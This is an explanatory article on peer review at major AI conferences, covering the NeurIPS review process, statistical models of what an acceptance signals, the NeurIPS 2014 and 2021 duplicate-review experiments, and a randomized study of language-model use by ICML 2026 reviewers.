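# Peer review and publication as signals of quality in research on advanced AI

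## How AI research is published and what a signal of quality is

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal decides whether to publish it. The most prestigious venues in artificial intelligence (AI) are three yearly conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Readers who cannot check a paper themselves often judge it partly by whether one of these conferences accepted it. Much AI research reaches the public by other routes, some of which involve no outside review.

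ICML and ICLR are large conferences. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference handled 23,918 papers in its main track. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that 40,458 submissions to ICLR 2027 had public ratings by early November 2026.

### One paper's path through NeurIPS

Suppose three researchers have a new method for training language models and want to present it at NeurIPS. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) gives the rules for submission. The researchers upload a PDF that omits their names and has at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, a checklist, and any long proofs or experimental details. They also choose a contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Negative Results", which affects how reviewers should apply the criteria. If the paper breaks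 the rules on format or anonymity, the organisers can reject it without review, which is called desk rejection.

Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Nobody may review a paper by someone they have co-written with in the last three years, or by someone from an organisation that employed them in that time. Each paper also gets an area chair, a senior reviewer who reads the reviews and recommends a decision. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS listed 21,921 reviewers and 1,985 area chairs for 21,575 submissions, or about eleven papers per area chair. The information scientist Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the peer review in academia, nearly always unpaid.

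NeurIPS's published timetable for 2026 allowed reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. Each reviewer summarises the paper, discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and lists questions for the authors. The reviewer also marks quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The overall score at this stage is the first-round rating, which the reviewer gives before seeing the authors' reply or discussing the paper with the other reviewers.

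A reviewer who chooses 5 on the NeurIPS confidence scale states that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, while one who chooses 3, "fairly confident", states that they did not. Reviewers may also skip the supplementary material. They may run submitted code, but NeurIPS does not list this among their duties. A paper can therefore receive good scores from reviewers who say they have not carefully checked its details.

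Next the area chair writes an initial meta-review, a short statement of what the authors would have to show to change the outcome. Some papers are likely to be rejected, a few are certain to be accepted, and the rest depend on answers to specific questions, such as whether a gap in a proof is fatal. The authors reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters, and can report new results but cannot revise the paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair first discuss the paper together, then the reviewers and area chair continue in a discussion the authors cannot see. Reviewers can change their scores throughout.

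The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS asks area chairs to give reviewers' comments more weight than their scores. They can overrule even unanimous reviewers if they justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review would. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, checks the recommendations for consistency and discusses them with the program chairs, who run the process. NeurIPS later publishes the reviews and discussion of every accepted paper, without the reviewers' names. It does the same for a rejected paper only if the authors ask.

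ICLR follows much the same sequence, but more openly. Authors can update the manuscript during review, and at the end the conference makes even rejected papers public, with their authors' names. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew about a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025 before the process ended.

### Why conferences carry the prestige

In most sciences, researchers report progress in conference talks and publish the finished work in a journal. Machine learning conference papers are instead full-length and archival, meaning that they count as the final publication and authors do not normally publish the same work again in a journal.

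Speed is a large part of the reason AI researchers favour conferences over journals. A conference has a fixed date, so its reviewers have a deadline. Papers that entered review at NeurIPS in late May 2026 were due to be presented in December. A journal has no such date, and its referees may ask for several rounds of revision. Because all the papers arrive at once, a conference can also recruit reviewers from the people submitting, which a journal that receives manuscripts a few at a time cannot easily do. The meeting itself is another attraction. The first NeurIPS, in 1987, drew about 600 scientists to Denver and produced 90 papers. The 2026 edition has 7,896 main-track papers and about 35,000 attendees, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, who also put the ICML 2026 total at 6,352, a little over a quarter of the papers that ICML handled. Places are limited and employers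 recognise the conferences' names, so publishing there carries prestige, which attracts more submissions and in turn adds to the prestige.

NeurIPS (2026), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track*, invited 88 papers from three journals for presentation at the conference to give them more visibility.

### The other routes

| Route | Who checks the work before it appears | Who checks it afterwards |
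|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Reviewers and area chairs, against a deadline | Readers who build on it; anyone who reads the published reviews |
| Journal article | An editor and referees, often over several revisions | Readers; the editor can issue a correction or retraction |
| Workshop paper | The workshop's own organisers and reviewers, usually more lightly | Attendees; conference reviewers, if the authors submit a fuller version |
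| Preprint | The authors; the site's moderators screen topic and form | Any reader; reviewers, if the authors submit it somewhere |
| Technical report or company blog post | The company's or institute's own staff | Outsiders, as far as the company gives them a model, code or data to test |
| Forum post | The author and whoever read a draft | Commenters, in public and very unevenly |

The journals closest to the field are the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Both take submissions all year.

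Workshop papers are easily mistaken for main conference papers, because "NeurIPS workshop" on a CV looks much like "NeurIPS". Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference. According to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, judging the organisers, the speakers and the topic. Each workshop then runs its own call for papers, and the main conference's committee does not see the submissions. NeurIPS notes in its reviewing guidelines that ideas in workshop papers may be "only partially supported or in progress". Even within the main programme, the main track, the datasets track and the position-paper track each have their own committee and criteria, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

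A preprint is a paper posted online, usually on the arXiv server, before or without peer review. It often later becomes a conference paper. The NeurIPS conference allows authors to post a preprint under their own names while the anonymous version is in review, and tells reviewers not to look for it. It also forbids authors to write "Under review at NeurIPS" on the public copy. A preprint that lists no venue may therefore be awaiting a decision, have been rejected, or never have been submitted. The missing acceptance is weak evidence of low quality, particularly for a recent paper.

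Much work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) first appears in company technical reports and posts on research forums, which get no outside review before release. How much scrutiny they get later depends on who takes an interest and what the authors disclose.

### Signals, and who relies on them

A signal of quality is an observable fact that should raise a reader's estimate of a paper's quality, such as acceptance at ICML, a successful replication by another group, working code, or an author's record of results that held up. The fact must be more common among good papers than bad ones, and the bigger the difference, the more the estimate should rise.

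Tidy notation, a plausible literature review and the usual tables used to show at least that a paper's author had been trained in the field. In a post on its submission policies for 2027, ICLR says that AI systems now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot understand or verify the claims in them. A paper's appearance is therefore poor evidence of its author's training or its quality, and the review decision matters more as a signal.

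According to the same post, institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power partly by publication, because the true impact of research may take years to show and they need an "intermediate quality signal". Arbuzov and colleagues name hiring committees, funders and promotion panels as users of this signal. Students are judged by publication too. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, a report for *China Science Daily*, described an initiative that asks Chinese professors not to rely on paper counts when they admit graduate students. Outside universities, review results shape public opinion and inform policy, as Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*. Journalists deciding whether to cover a claim, and officials deciding whether to regulate because of it, rarely have the means to test it.

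The official mainly needs to know whether the claim is true, while a hiring committee may care more about whether the candidate finds problems worth solving.

### Three meanings of quality

"Quality" can refer to correctness, importance or novelty. A paper is correct if its claims hold and its evidence supports them. It is important if the result matters to other researchers or to the world, and novel if it adds something people did not already know. NeurIPS reviewers score these separately as quality (in the narrow sense of technical soundness), significance and originality, and they also score the clarity of the writing.

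A result can be correct and important without being novel. The NeurIPS guidelines give the example that a linear classifier, which can only divide data with a straight line, cannot separate data whose true boundary is a curve. This has a rigorous proof and matters a great deal to anyone choosing a method, but every reader in the field already knows it, so a paper presenting it today would fail on originality.

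That rejection would be no evidence against the theorem. Acceptance is also ambiguous, since the decision combines several judgements into one yes or no, and someone reading "accepted at NeurIPS" cannot tell which of them led to the acceptance. ICLR's chairs treat correctness and significance as independent, and count novelty as part of significance. They say correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, whereas significance is "entirely subjective" and depends on a community's shared taste. Reviewers have only a few weeks for each batch of papers, so they probably lean towards judging significance, which takes less work.

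### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much independent reviewers or committees agree about the same paper. Validity is how well a review decision reflects what it is meant to measure, such as correctness or importance. A claim about validity has to specify what is being measured, because a committee could be good at spotting important work but poor at spotting false theorems.

Agreement between reviewers (reliability) can rise while the accuracy of their scores (validity) falls, because reviewers may share tastes that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of the paper's true quality and a personal error, which are independent of each other and vary equally from paper to paper. Two reviewers' scores then have a correlation of 0.50 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none), and each score has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Now suppose all reviewers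 also share a taste unrelated to quality, such as a liking for a fashionable topic, and its effect on scores varies as much as each of the other two parts. The correlation between reviewers rises to 0.67, but each score's correlation with true quality falls to 0.58.

Adding reviewers would not correct for a taste they share, because averaging cancels only their individual errors. NeurIPS acknowledges such a taste when it warns its area chairs that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment, to the advantage of mainstream approaches.

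Machine reviewers are language models that write reviews or score papers. In an extreme case, a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following its instructions to reviewers. Four of the six accepted nearly every paper, so they agreed with one another almost completely, but an editor could have learned almost nothing from their verdicts about which papers were sound.

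Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate their scores can be. If reviewers' personal errors are independent, the correlation between one reviewer's score and a paper's true quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two reviewers' scores. Reliability, the extent to which reviewers agree, is therefore worth measuring. It is also much easier to measure than validity, the extent to which scores reflect quality, because a conference can send the same papers to two committees and compare their decisions. Measuring validity requires a standard outside the review, such as a later audit for errors or a record of which papers other researchers went on to use.

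## What an acceptance can tell a reader in theory

A conference can measure how closely two reviewers agree about the same paper. With a few assumptions, a reader can work out from that number alone how much an acceptance should raise their opinion of a paper.

### The latent-quality model

Statistical work on peer review usually starts from a simple model in which every paper has a quality that nobody can observe directly. Each reviewer's score equals that quality plus an error, and reviewers' errors are independent of one another. The conference averages each paper's scores and accepts the papers with the highest averages until it runs out of places. In this model, peer review is "an estimation problem before it is a decision problem", as *Rejoinder* (2026) puts it in reply to comments on an experiment at ICML 2023.

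Let r be the correlation between two reviews of the same paper. In this model, r is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers. The rest comes from reviewers' errors. If r is 0.2, the review noise, which is the variation among reviews of one paper divided by the variation between papers, is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated a value close to this for recent first-round ratings at ICLR.

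Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. With k reviews per paper, the errors contribute only (1 − r)/k to the variation in the average, while quality still contributes r. The reliability of the average, meaning the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers, is therefore

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For r = 0.2 and three reviews, this is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. As with single reviews, the square root is the correlation with latent quality, here 0.65.

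### From an acceptance to odds

Readers can use Bayes' rule to turn these correlations into updated odds that an accepted paper is good. The updated odds equal the odds before the reader learned of the acceptance, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that a good paper is accepted, divided by the chance that a paper that isn't good is accepted.

Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and a paper counts as good if it is in the best quarter by latent quality. With r = 0.2, three reviews per paper, and normally distributed quality and errors, the conference accepts 57% of the good papers and 14% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4. Before the decision, the odds that a submission is good are 1 to 3. An acceptance raises them to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%, and a rejection lowers them to 1 to 6, a probability of 14%.

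A reader who knows the research group's earlier work might already give the paper a 50% chance of being good, and an acceptance would then raise that to 80%. But the reader would be counting the same evidence twice if their good opinion rests on something that also swayed the reviewers, such as a fashionable topic.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of reviews, keeping r at 0.2 and the acceptance rate at a quarter.

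| Reviews per paper | Reliability of the average | Correlation with latent quality | Share of the best quarter that gets in | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 45% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 57% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 61% | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 79% | 11 |

Adding reviews improves accuracy slowly. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted the same model to NeurIPS and estimated the review noise at 2.45, equivalent to an r of 0.29. In their simulation, 63% of the best quarter of papers are accepted, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. Raising the number of reviews from three to eight would increase the chance of acceptance for a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% from 74% to 90%, but would take nearly three times as many reviewer hours.

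The prior odds matter most for rare distinctions. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers as "spotlights" or for oral presentation, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the papers truly in the top 2.5% receive either honour. The likelihood ratio is nearly 10, but the prior odds are only 1 to 39, so four in five of the honoured papers come from outside the top 2.5%.

### Papers near the acceptance line

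The verdict is least informative for papers close to the acceptance line, the score that divides accepted from rejected papers. In the three-review example, a paper with an average score just above the line and one just below it each have about a 38% chance of belonging in the best quarter, though NeurIPS accepts only the first. A paper with an average score two standard deviations above the mean has an 80% chance of belonging there. The 57% figure for accepted papers is an average over clear and narrow acceptances, so where the conference publishes the scores, a reader learns more from them than from the verdict.

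When papers are grouped by quality instead of score, an acceptance still distinguishes distant groups much better than neighbouring ones. In the NeurIPS simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% gets in 98% of the time and a paper in the bottom half 5% of the time, so an acceptance shifts the odds towards the former by a factor of about 20. Papers ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% get in 51% of the time. Based on the remaining places, those between the top 25% and the top 50% get in roughly a quarter of the time. An acceptance therefore shifts the odds between these two neighbouring groups by a factor of only about 2.

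Review noise is a ratio, so it can also rise when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose the variance of reviewers' errors stays at 4 while the variance in quality between papers falls from 1 to 0.5, perhaps because most of the new submissions are middling. Then r falls from 0.20 to 0.11, and the correlation between a three-review average and latent quality falls from 0.65 to 0.52. Statisticians call this range restriction, and Arbuzov and colleagues found signs of it at ICLR between 2023 and 2025. For the same reason, a conference that turned away weak papers before review would probably see its reviewers agree less about the rest. Low agreement is therefore poor evidence of careless reviewing. The resulting mistakes also do less harm, because the papers being confused are closer in quality.

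### What resubmission does to the signal

The analysis so far applies to a paper submitted only once, but authors often send a rejected paper somewhere else. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found that many papers rejected from NeurIPS in 2014 soon appeared in other high-quality venues.

Suppose a good paper has a 40% chance of acceptance at each attempt and a weak one 15%, and that the attempts are independent. The likelihood ratio for acceptance on the first attempt is 40/15, or 2.7. Within three attempts, a good paper gets in with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and a weak one with probability 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, so the ratio falls to 2.0. Within ten attempts, the probabilities are 99% and 80%. The ratio is then only 1.2, which makes an acceptance very weak evidence of quality.

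A reader who knew how many times a paper had been submitted could judge its quality more accurately. An acceptance after two rejections has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Three rejections cut the odds that the paper is good to about a third of what they were. A reader can sometimes find this history in ICLR's public records, but seldom in NeurIPS's. The example also leaves out revision. If the authors used the reviews to improve the paper, the accepted version may be better than the rejected ones.

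Resubmission could even strengthen the signal if authors knew how good their papers were and did not submit the weak ones. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies a prestigious conference whose authors have a guaranteed alternative, such as posting the paper online. Authors who know their paper's quality learn nothing from a rejection, so they either take the alternative at once or resubmit until the paper is accepted. If a conference place is worth twice as much as the alternative and each round of delay reduces the value of a place by 10%, resubmitting is the better choice whenever the chance of acceptance per round is above 1 in 11.

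Every submitted paper then gets in eventually, although the conference rejects most of the weaker ones each time. Zhang and colleagues call this the resubmission paradox. An acceptance then means that the paper is above the level at which authors consider submission worthwhile. That level is usually lower than the official standard, because patient authors can resubmit a mediocre paper until they get lucky. With one review per paper, normally distributed errors and the 1-in-11 chance above, the conference has to set its official standard 1.3 standard deviations of reviewer error above the quality it wants to enforce.

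Real authors do not seem to know their papers' quality nearly that well. In a survey that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, the median author at NeurIPS 2021 predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 25% of submissions. When Zhang and colleagues simulated authors with only a rough sense of their papers' quality, the trade-off between the quality of the conference's programme and the burden on reviewers was considerably worse. The example with three independent attempts probably describes most AI papers better than the paradox does.

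### Where the assumptions fail

The model reproduces some features of real reviews. In their ICLR study, Arbuzov and colleagues looked for papers with one review far below the rest, which would be more common than the model predicts if some reviewers were unusually harsh. In the first-round ratings for 2025, 5.2% of papers fit this pattern, compared with 5.1% in the fitted model. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation with four reviewers per paper and normally distributed errors, also produces a disagreement rate close to that of two real NeurIPS committees.

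The assumption that reviewers score independently looks less plausible once they have read each other's comments. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fitted a version of the model to ICLR's scores after discussion. In 2020, 24% of papers received the same score from all their reviewers, compared with 19% under the fitted model. If discussion moves reviewers' scores closer together, the fit treats the extra agreement as information about the paper, and so overstates how far a fresh committee would agree with the first.

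Shared tastes do more damage, because no one can detect them from the scores alone. Suppose r is 0.2, but half of what reviewers share is a taste unrelated to merit. The correlation between a three-review average and merit is then 0.46 instead of 0.65. Averaging twenty reviews raises it only to 0.65, and no number of reviews could raise it above 0.71.

"Latent quality" in these models therefore means only whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. The likelihood ratio of 4 in the example above applies to whether a paper is among those that reviewers in general would prefer. A reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a different ratio, which cannot be estimated from agreement between reviewers.

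Legitimate differences of taste also count as error in the model. One reviewer may value a method that works well in practice while another wants to know why it works, and both may be right even if they give the same paper different scores. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) gives some evidence of this from 33,371 reviews at NeurIPS 2022. It estimated how reviewers typically combined their marks for separate criteria into an overall score. Individual reviewers' scores differed from that estimate by an average of 0.4 points on a scale adjusted to seven points, so reviewers who gave the same marks on the criteria still gave different overall scores.

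Cortes and Lawrence suspect that "quality" at NeurIPS mixes several separate things. The 2014 instructions described the criteria separately, but reviewers had to give a single score. If reviewers weigh the criteria differently, some of the measured noise is real information that is lost when their scores are averaged. A reader who cares mainly about one criterion would do better to read the reviews than to rely on the decision.

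### How submissions and review quality affect each other

The calculations so far hold the review noise fixed. Several theorists have asked what happens if a large number of submissions makes reviews less accurate, which in turn attracts more submissions. The fullest treatment is Bergstrom and Gross (2026), *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, in *PLOS Biology*.

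In Bergstrom and Gross's model, an elite journal has a fixed number of places, and each author has a rough idea of how good their own paper is. Authors lose something by submitting, mainly through delay, so they submit only if their chance of acceptance is high enough. If a place is worth five times what they lose by submitting, they submit when they think their chance is above 20%. If it is worth ten times that loss, 10% is enough. The journal therefore benefits from two filters. Authors hold back weak papers, which Bergstrom and Gross call screening, and reviewers then sort the submissions.

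Noisier reviews weaken both filters. They reduce the advantage of strong papers, so fewer of these meet the journal's standard, and the journal has to adjust it to fill its places. Authors who had been just short of submitting now have a better chance of acceptance, so more of them submit. Editors must then ask more of their best reviewers or recruit less accurate ones, which makes reviews noisier still and attracts more submissions. For the same reason, a temporary surge in submissions can take a long time to fade. The process normally settles at a new balance, and Bergstrom and Gross think it is unlikely to continue until every author submits everything.

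Noisy reviews harm authors and reviewers more clearly than they harm readers. With a single journal, noisier reviews always increase the reviewing load, but they can either raise or lower the quality of published papers. In a numerical example, adding more elite journals improved the quality of what they published because good papers had more chances, although rejections and reviews also increased. In the extreme case of perfectly informed authors and unlimited journals, only the best papers are submitted and all of them are accepted, so reviewing serves only to deter weaker submissions.

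Bergstrom and Gross suggest several ways to slow the cycle, including paying reviewers, passing a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal, and rewarding publication in elite journals less. A journal that doesn't share its reviewers also gains by rejecting more papers without review. Journals that share reviewers have too little reason to do this, because each gets the full benefit of a review but suffers only part of the harm from tiring the reviewers.

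Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, estimated that when 10% of papers are accepted, a moderate increase in noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 14%, and a doubling lowers it by 22%. These estimates leave out any change in which authors submit, so the full harm could be greater. To lighten the load on reviewers, Tang et al. propose a lottery in which authors volunteer for a chance of random rejection before review.

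The case for the lottery depends on how steeply noise rises with load, and Tang and colleagues assume a very steep relationship. In their main examples, removing a tenth of the papers would cut the noise by 57%, though they acknowledge that the data for setting this figure are limited. In their own tabulation of ICLR scores, which Arbuzov and colleagues discuss, the spread among reviews of the same paper stayed level from 2022 to 2025 while the number of reviewed papers more than tripled. That is hard to reconcile with such a strong effect, at least at ICLR.

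Authors may also change what they work on. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers who choose between checking claims carefully and relying on superficial signs of merit. In the model, superficial reviewing increases the reward for safe, polished work. If that work takes little effort to produce, submissions increase and careful reviewing becomes more burdensome.

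Under some conditions the model has two stable outcomes, exploratory research with careful reviews and acceptance-seeking work with superficial reviews. Once a field has settled into the second, an author who switches to exploratory work gets little recognition, and a reviewer who switches to careful checking takes on a heavy load for little reward. A small reform may then achieve nothing, but a larger one that got enough people to switch at once could have a lasting effect even if the reform itself were temporary. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and do not predict what will happen at any particular conference.

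It is uncertain whether AI conferences are in such a cycle. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared reviews across major AI and machine learning conferences and found no consistent decline in their median quality over time. This counts against the simplest account, in which overload makes the typical review steadily worse. But they measured how useful reviews were to editors and authors, and a useful review can still misjudge a paper. A direct test would need data on individual reviewers' accuracy from year to year and on where rejected papers go next, and public ratings include neither.

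## Experiments that ran the review twice or changed its rules

The models above estimate the noise in peer review from the spread of scores. A conference can also measure it directly through duplicate review, in which two independent committees judge the same papers. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021. Other experiments randomly varied a single rule, such as whether reviewers see the authors' names, to measure its effect on the verdict.

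### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random for review by two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 166 papers completed the process and the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

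That figure was roughly what people expected. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in a public forecast was about 30%. People were more surprised by the share of accepted papers that the other committee had rejected. In *The NIPS Experiment*, a December 2014 blog post (NIPS is the old abbreviation for NeurIPS), Price put this share at about 57%. Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers, but assumed that each had accepted 22.5% of its papers, which would be 37 or 38. One committee actually accepted 43 and the other 44, with 22 in common, so the other committee rejected 21 of 43 and 22 of 44, an average of 49.5%. This is the correct figure for 2014, but with so few papers it is only a rough guide to what NeurIPS would find if it repeated the experiment many times. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 62%.

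The 2021 experiment was five times as large. As program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues copied a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees did not know about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates. When authors received their first reviews, 882 of the copied papers were still under consideration. The committees disagreed about 203 of them (23.0%).

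| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, a small share of the total because 580 were accepted by neither committee. Of the committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers the other committee did not accept, so about half the accepted list would change if another committee reviewed the submissions. The committees also recorded 1,363 rejections and withdrawals. In 203 of those cases (14.9%) the other committee accepted the paper, which is the chance that a rejected paper would get in on a second try.

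Two committees choosing papers at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. Each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 22.7% of those the other rejected. The real committees both accepted 99 papers, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

The second review repeated 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. Most of that gap comes from the low acceptance rate, because a lottery with the same acceptance rate would have repeated 77% of rejections. Reversals of both kinds were about 35% less common than under such a lottery, so these figures do not show that reviewers recognise bad papers more easily than good ones.

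Authors withdrew 118 of the 580 papers after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate of disagreement would be 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014, when only four papers dropped out and the chairs excluded them. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no sign that this growth made decisions more arbitrary.

The latent-quality model reproduces the 2021 table if the two panels' average scores have a correlation of about 0.56. The real committees' final average scores had a correlation of 0.586, so the model fits well. It implies that acceptance is evidence that a paper is in the best quarter, with a likelihood ratio of about 5, similar to the NeurIPS simulation described earlier.

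Price suggested a very different model that fits the verdicts almost as well: half the submissions might be poor and reliably rejected, with a coin flip deciding the rest. That would give 25% acceptance, 25% disagreement and a reversal of half the acceptances, which is very close to the 2014 result. If Price's model were right, an acceptance would show only that a paper was in the better half of submissions. In the latent-quality model, the better papers within that half are also more likely to be accepted. The committees' verdicts alone cannot show which model is closer to the truth.

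### Stricter selection

In 2021 area chairs could note that a recommendation might move up or down a grade. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these notes to work out how the results would have changed if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Papers the committees disagree on | Accepted papers the other committee rejects | The same share under a lottery |
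|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual list, minus posters marked as movable | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual list, plus rejections marked as movable | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Committees at a stricter conference disagree on fewer papers because they reject nearly everything, but which papers get in depends more on which committee reviews them. Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did would not have improved the selection any further relative to a lottery.

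The committees agreed least on which papers deserved a spotlight or an oral presentation. One picked 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common, compared with about one expected by chance. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, a blog post that preceded their paper, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues pointed out that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights (13 of 25 and 13 of 23).

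The full table of outcomes also shows that when one committee honoured a paper, the other accepted it 52% of the time, compared with 49% when the first had accepted it as an ordinary poster. The latent-quality model would predict about 70% for the honoured papers. The sample is small, but it suggests that honours depend heavily on something other than what reviewers' scores have in common. The chairs who award them also consider, for example, whether a paper will interest a broad audience. A NeurIPS spotlight is probably only slightly better evidence of quality than an ordinary acceptance.

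### Why the committees differed

After the decisions, the 2021 organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and asked them to explain the disagreement. They received replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the replies, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. The chairs who replied may have been more diligent than the rest, and chairs from both committees replied about only 18 papers.

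The chairs' marks also suggest that many of the disagreements were mild. Chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could move by one grade. If pairs of decisions that such a move would have reconciled are counted as consistent, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

In more serious disagreements, expert reviewers differed about how much a contribution was worth, or one committee found closely related earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers turned down four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other had found what they considered a fatal flaw. For two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both. These cases are the most worrying for a reader who takes acceptance as a sign of correctness, since with only one committee, the decision would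 have depended on who happened to read the paper.

The authors' behaviour may have distorted the results slightly. The organisers asked them to answer both sets of reviews independently, but for 50 papers the authors replied only to the committee that gave the higher scores. Only two of these papers were accepted. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others, perhaps because some authors put less effort into one of their replies.

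### Discussion among reviewers

In the 2021 experiment, the two committees reached opposite verdicts on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Unanimity therefore does not guarantee that other reviewers would agree, particularly once the reviewers have talked to one another. The correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose after discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586.

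Discussion brings the reviewers of a single paper closer together. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) found that the standard deviation of a paper's scores at ICML 2020 fell by about a fifth after discussion, from 1.1 points on a six-point scale. They also cite a study from 2000 in which discussion raised agreement within each pair of medical reviewers but not between pairs. Scores recorded after discussion therefore make peer review look more reliable than it is.

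Reviewers might converge because they follow whoever speaks first. To test this, Stelmakh and colleagues took 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had received differing scores. For 755 papers chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join. They reversed the order for the other 789. They did not tell reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

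Many reviewers complied. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding would produce the opposite pattern, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher when the favourable reviewer was asked to go first, so any advantage from a friendly opening is probably tiny. Reviewers who opened a discussion tended to move their own scores towards the average of the paper's reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues compared only the most and least favourable reviewers, so a discussion opened by a reviewer with a middling view, or by the area chair, might go differently.

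### Language models at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned all use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers could state a preference. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the papers and reviewers for which either was acceptable. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this random assignment to make two comparisons.

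In the first, the organisers moved a random tenth of the 16,877 eligible papers to the conservative policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, with a margin of error of about two percentage points on the difference. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Kim and colleagues found that adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings.

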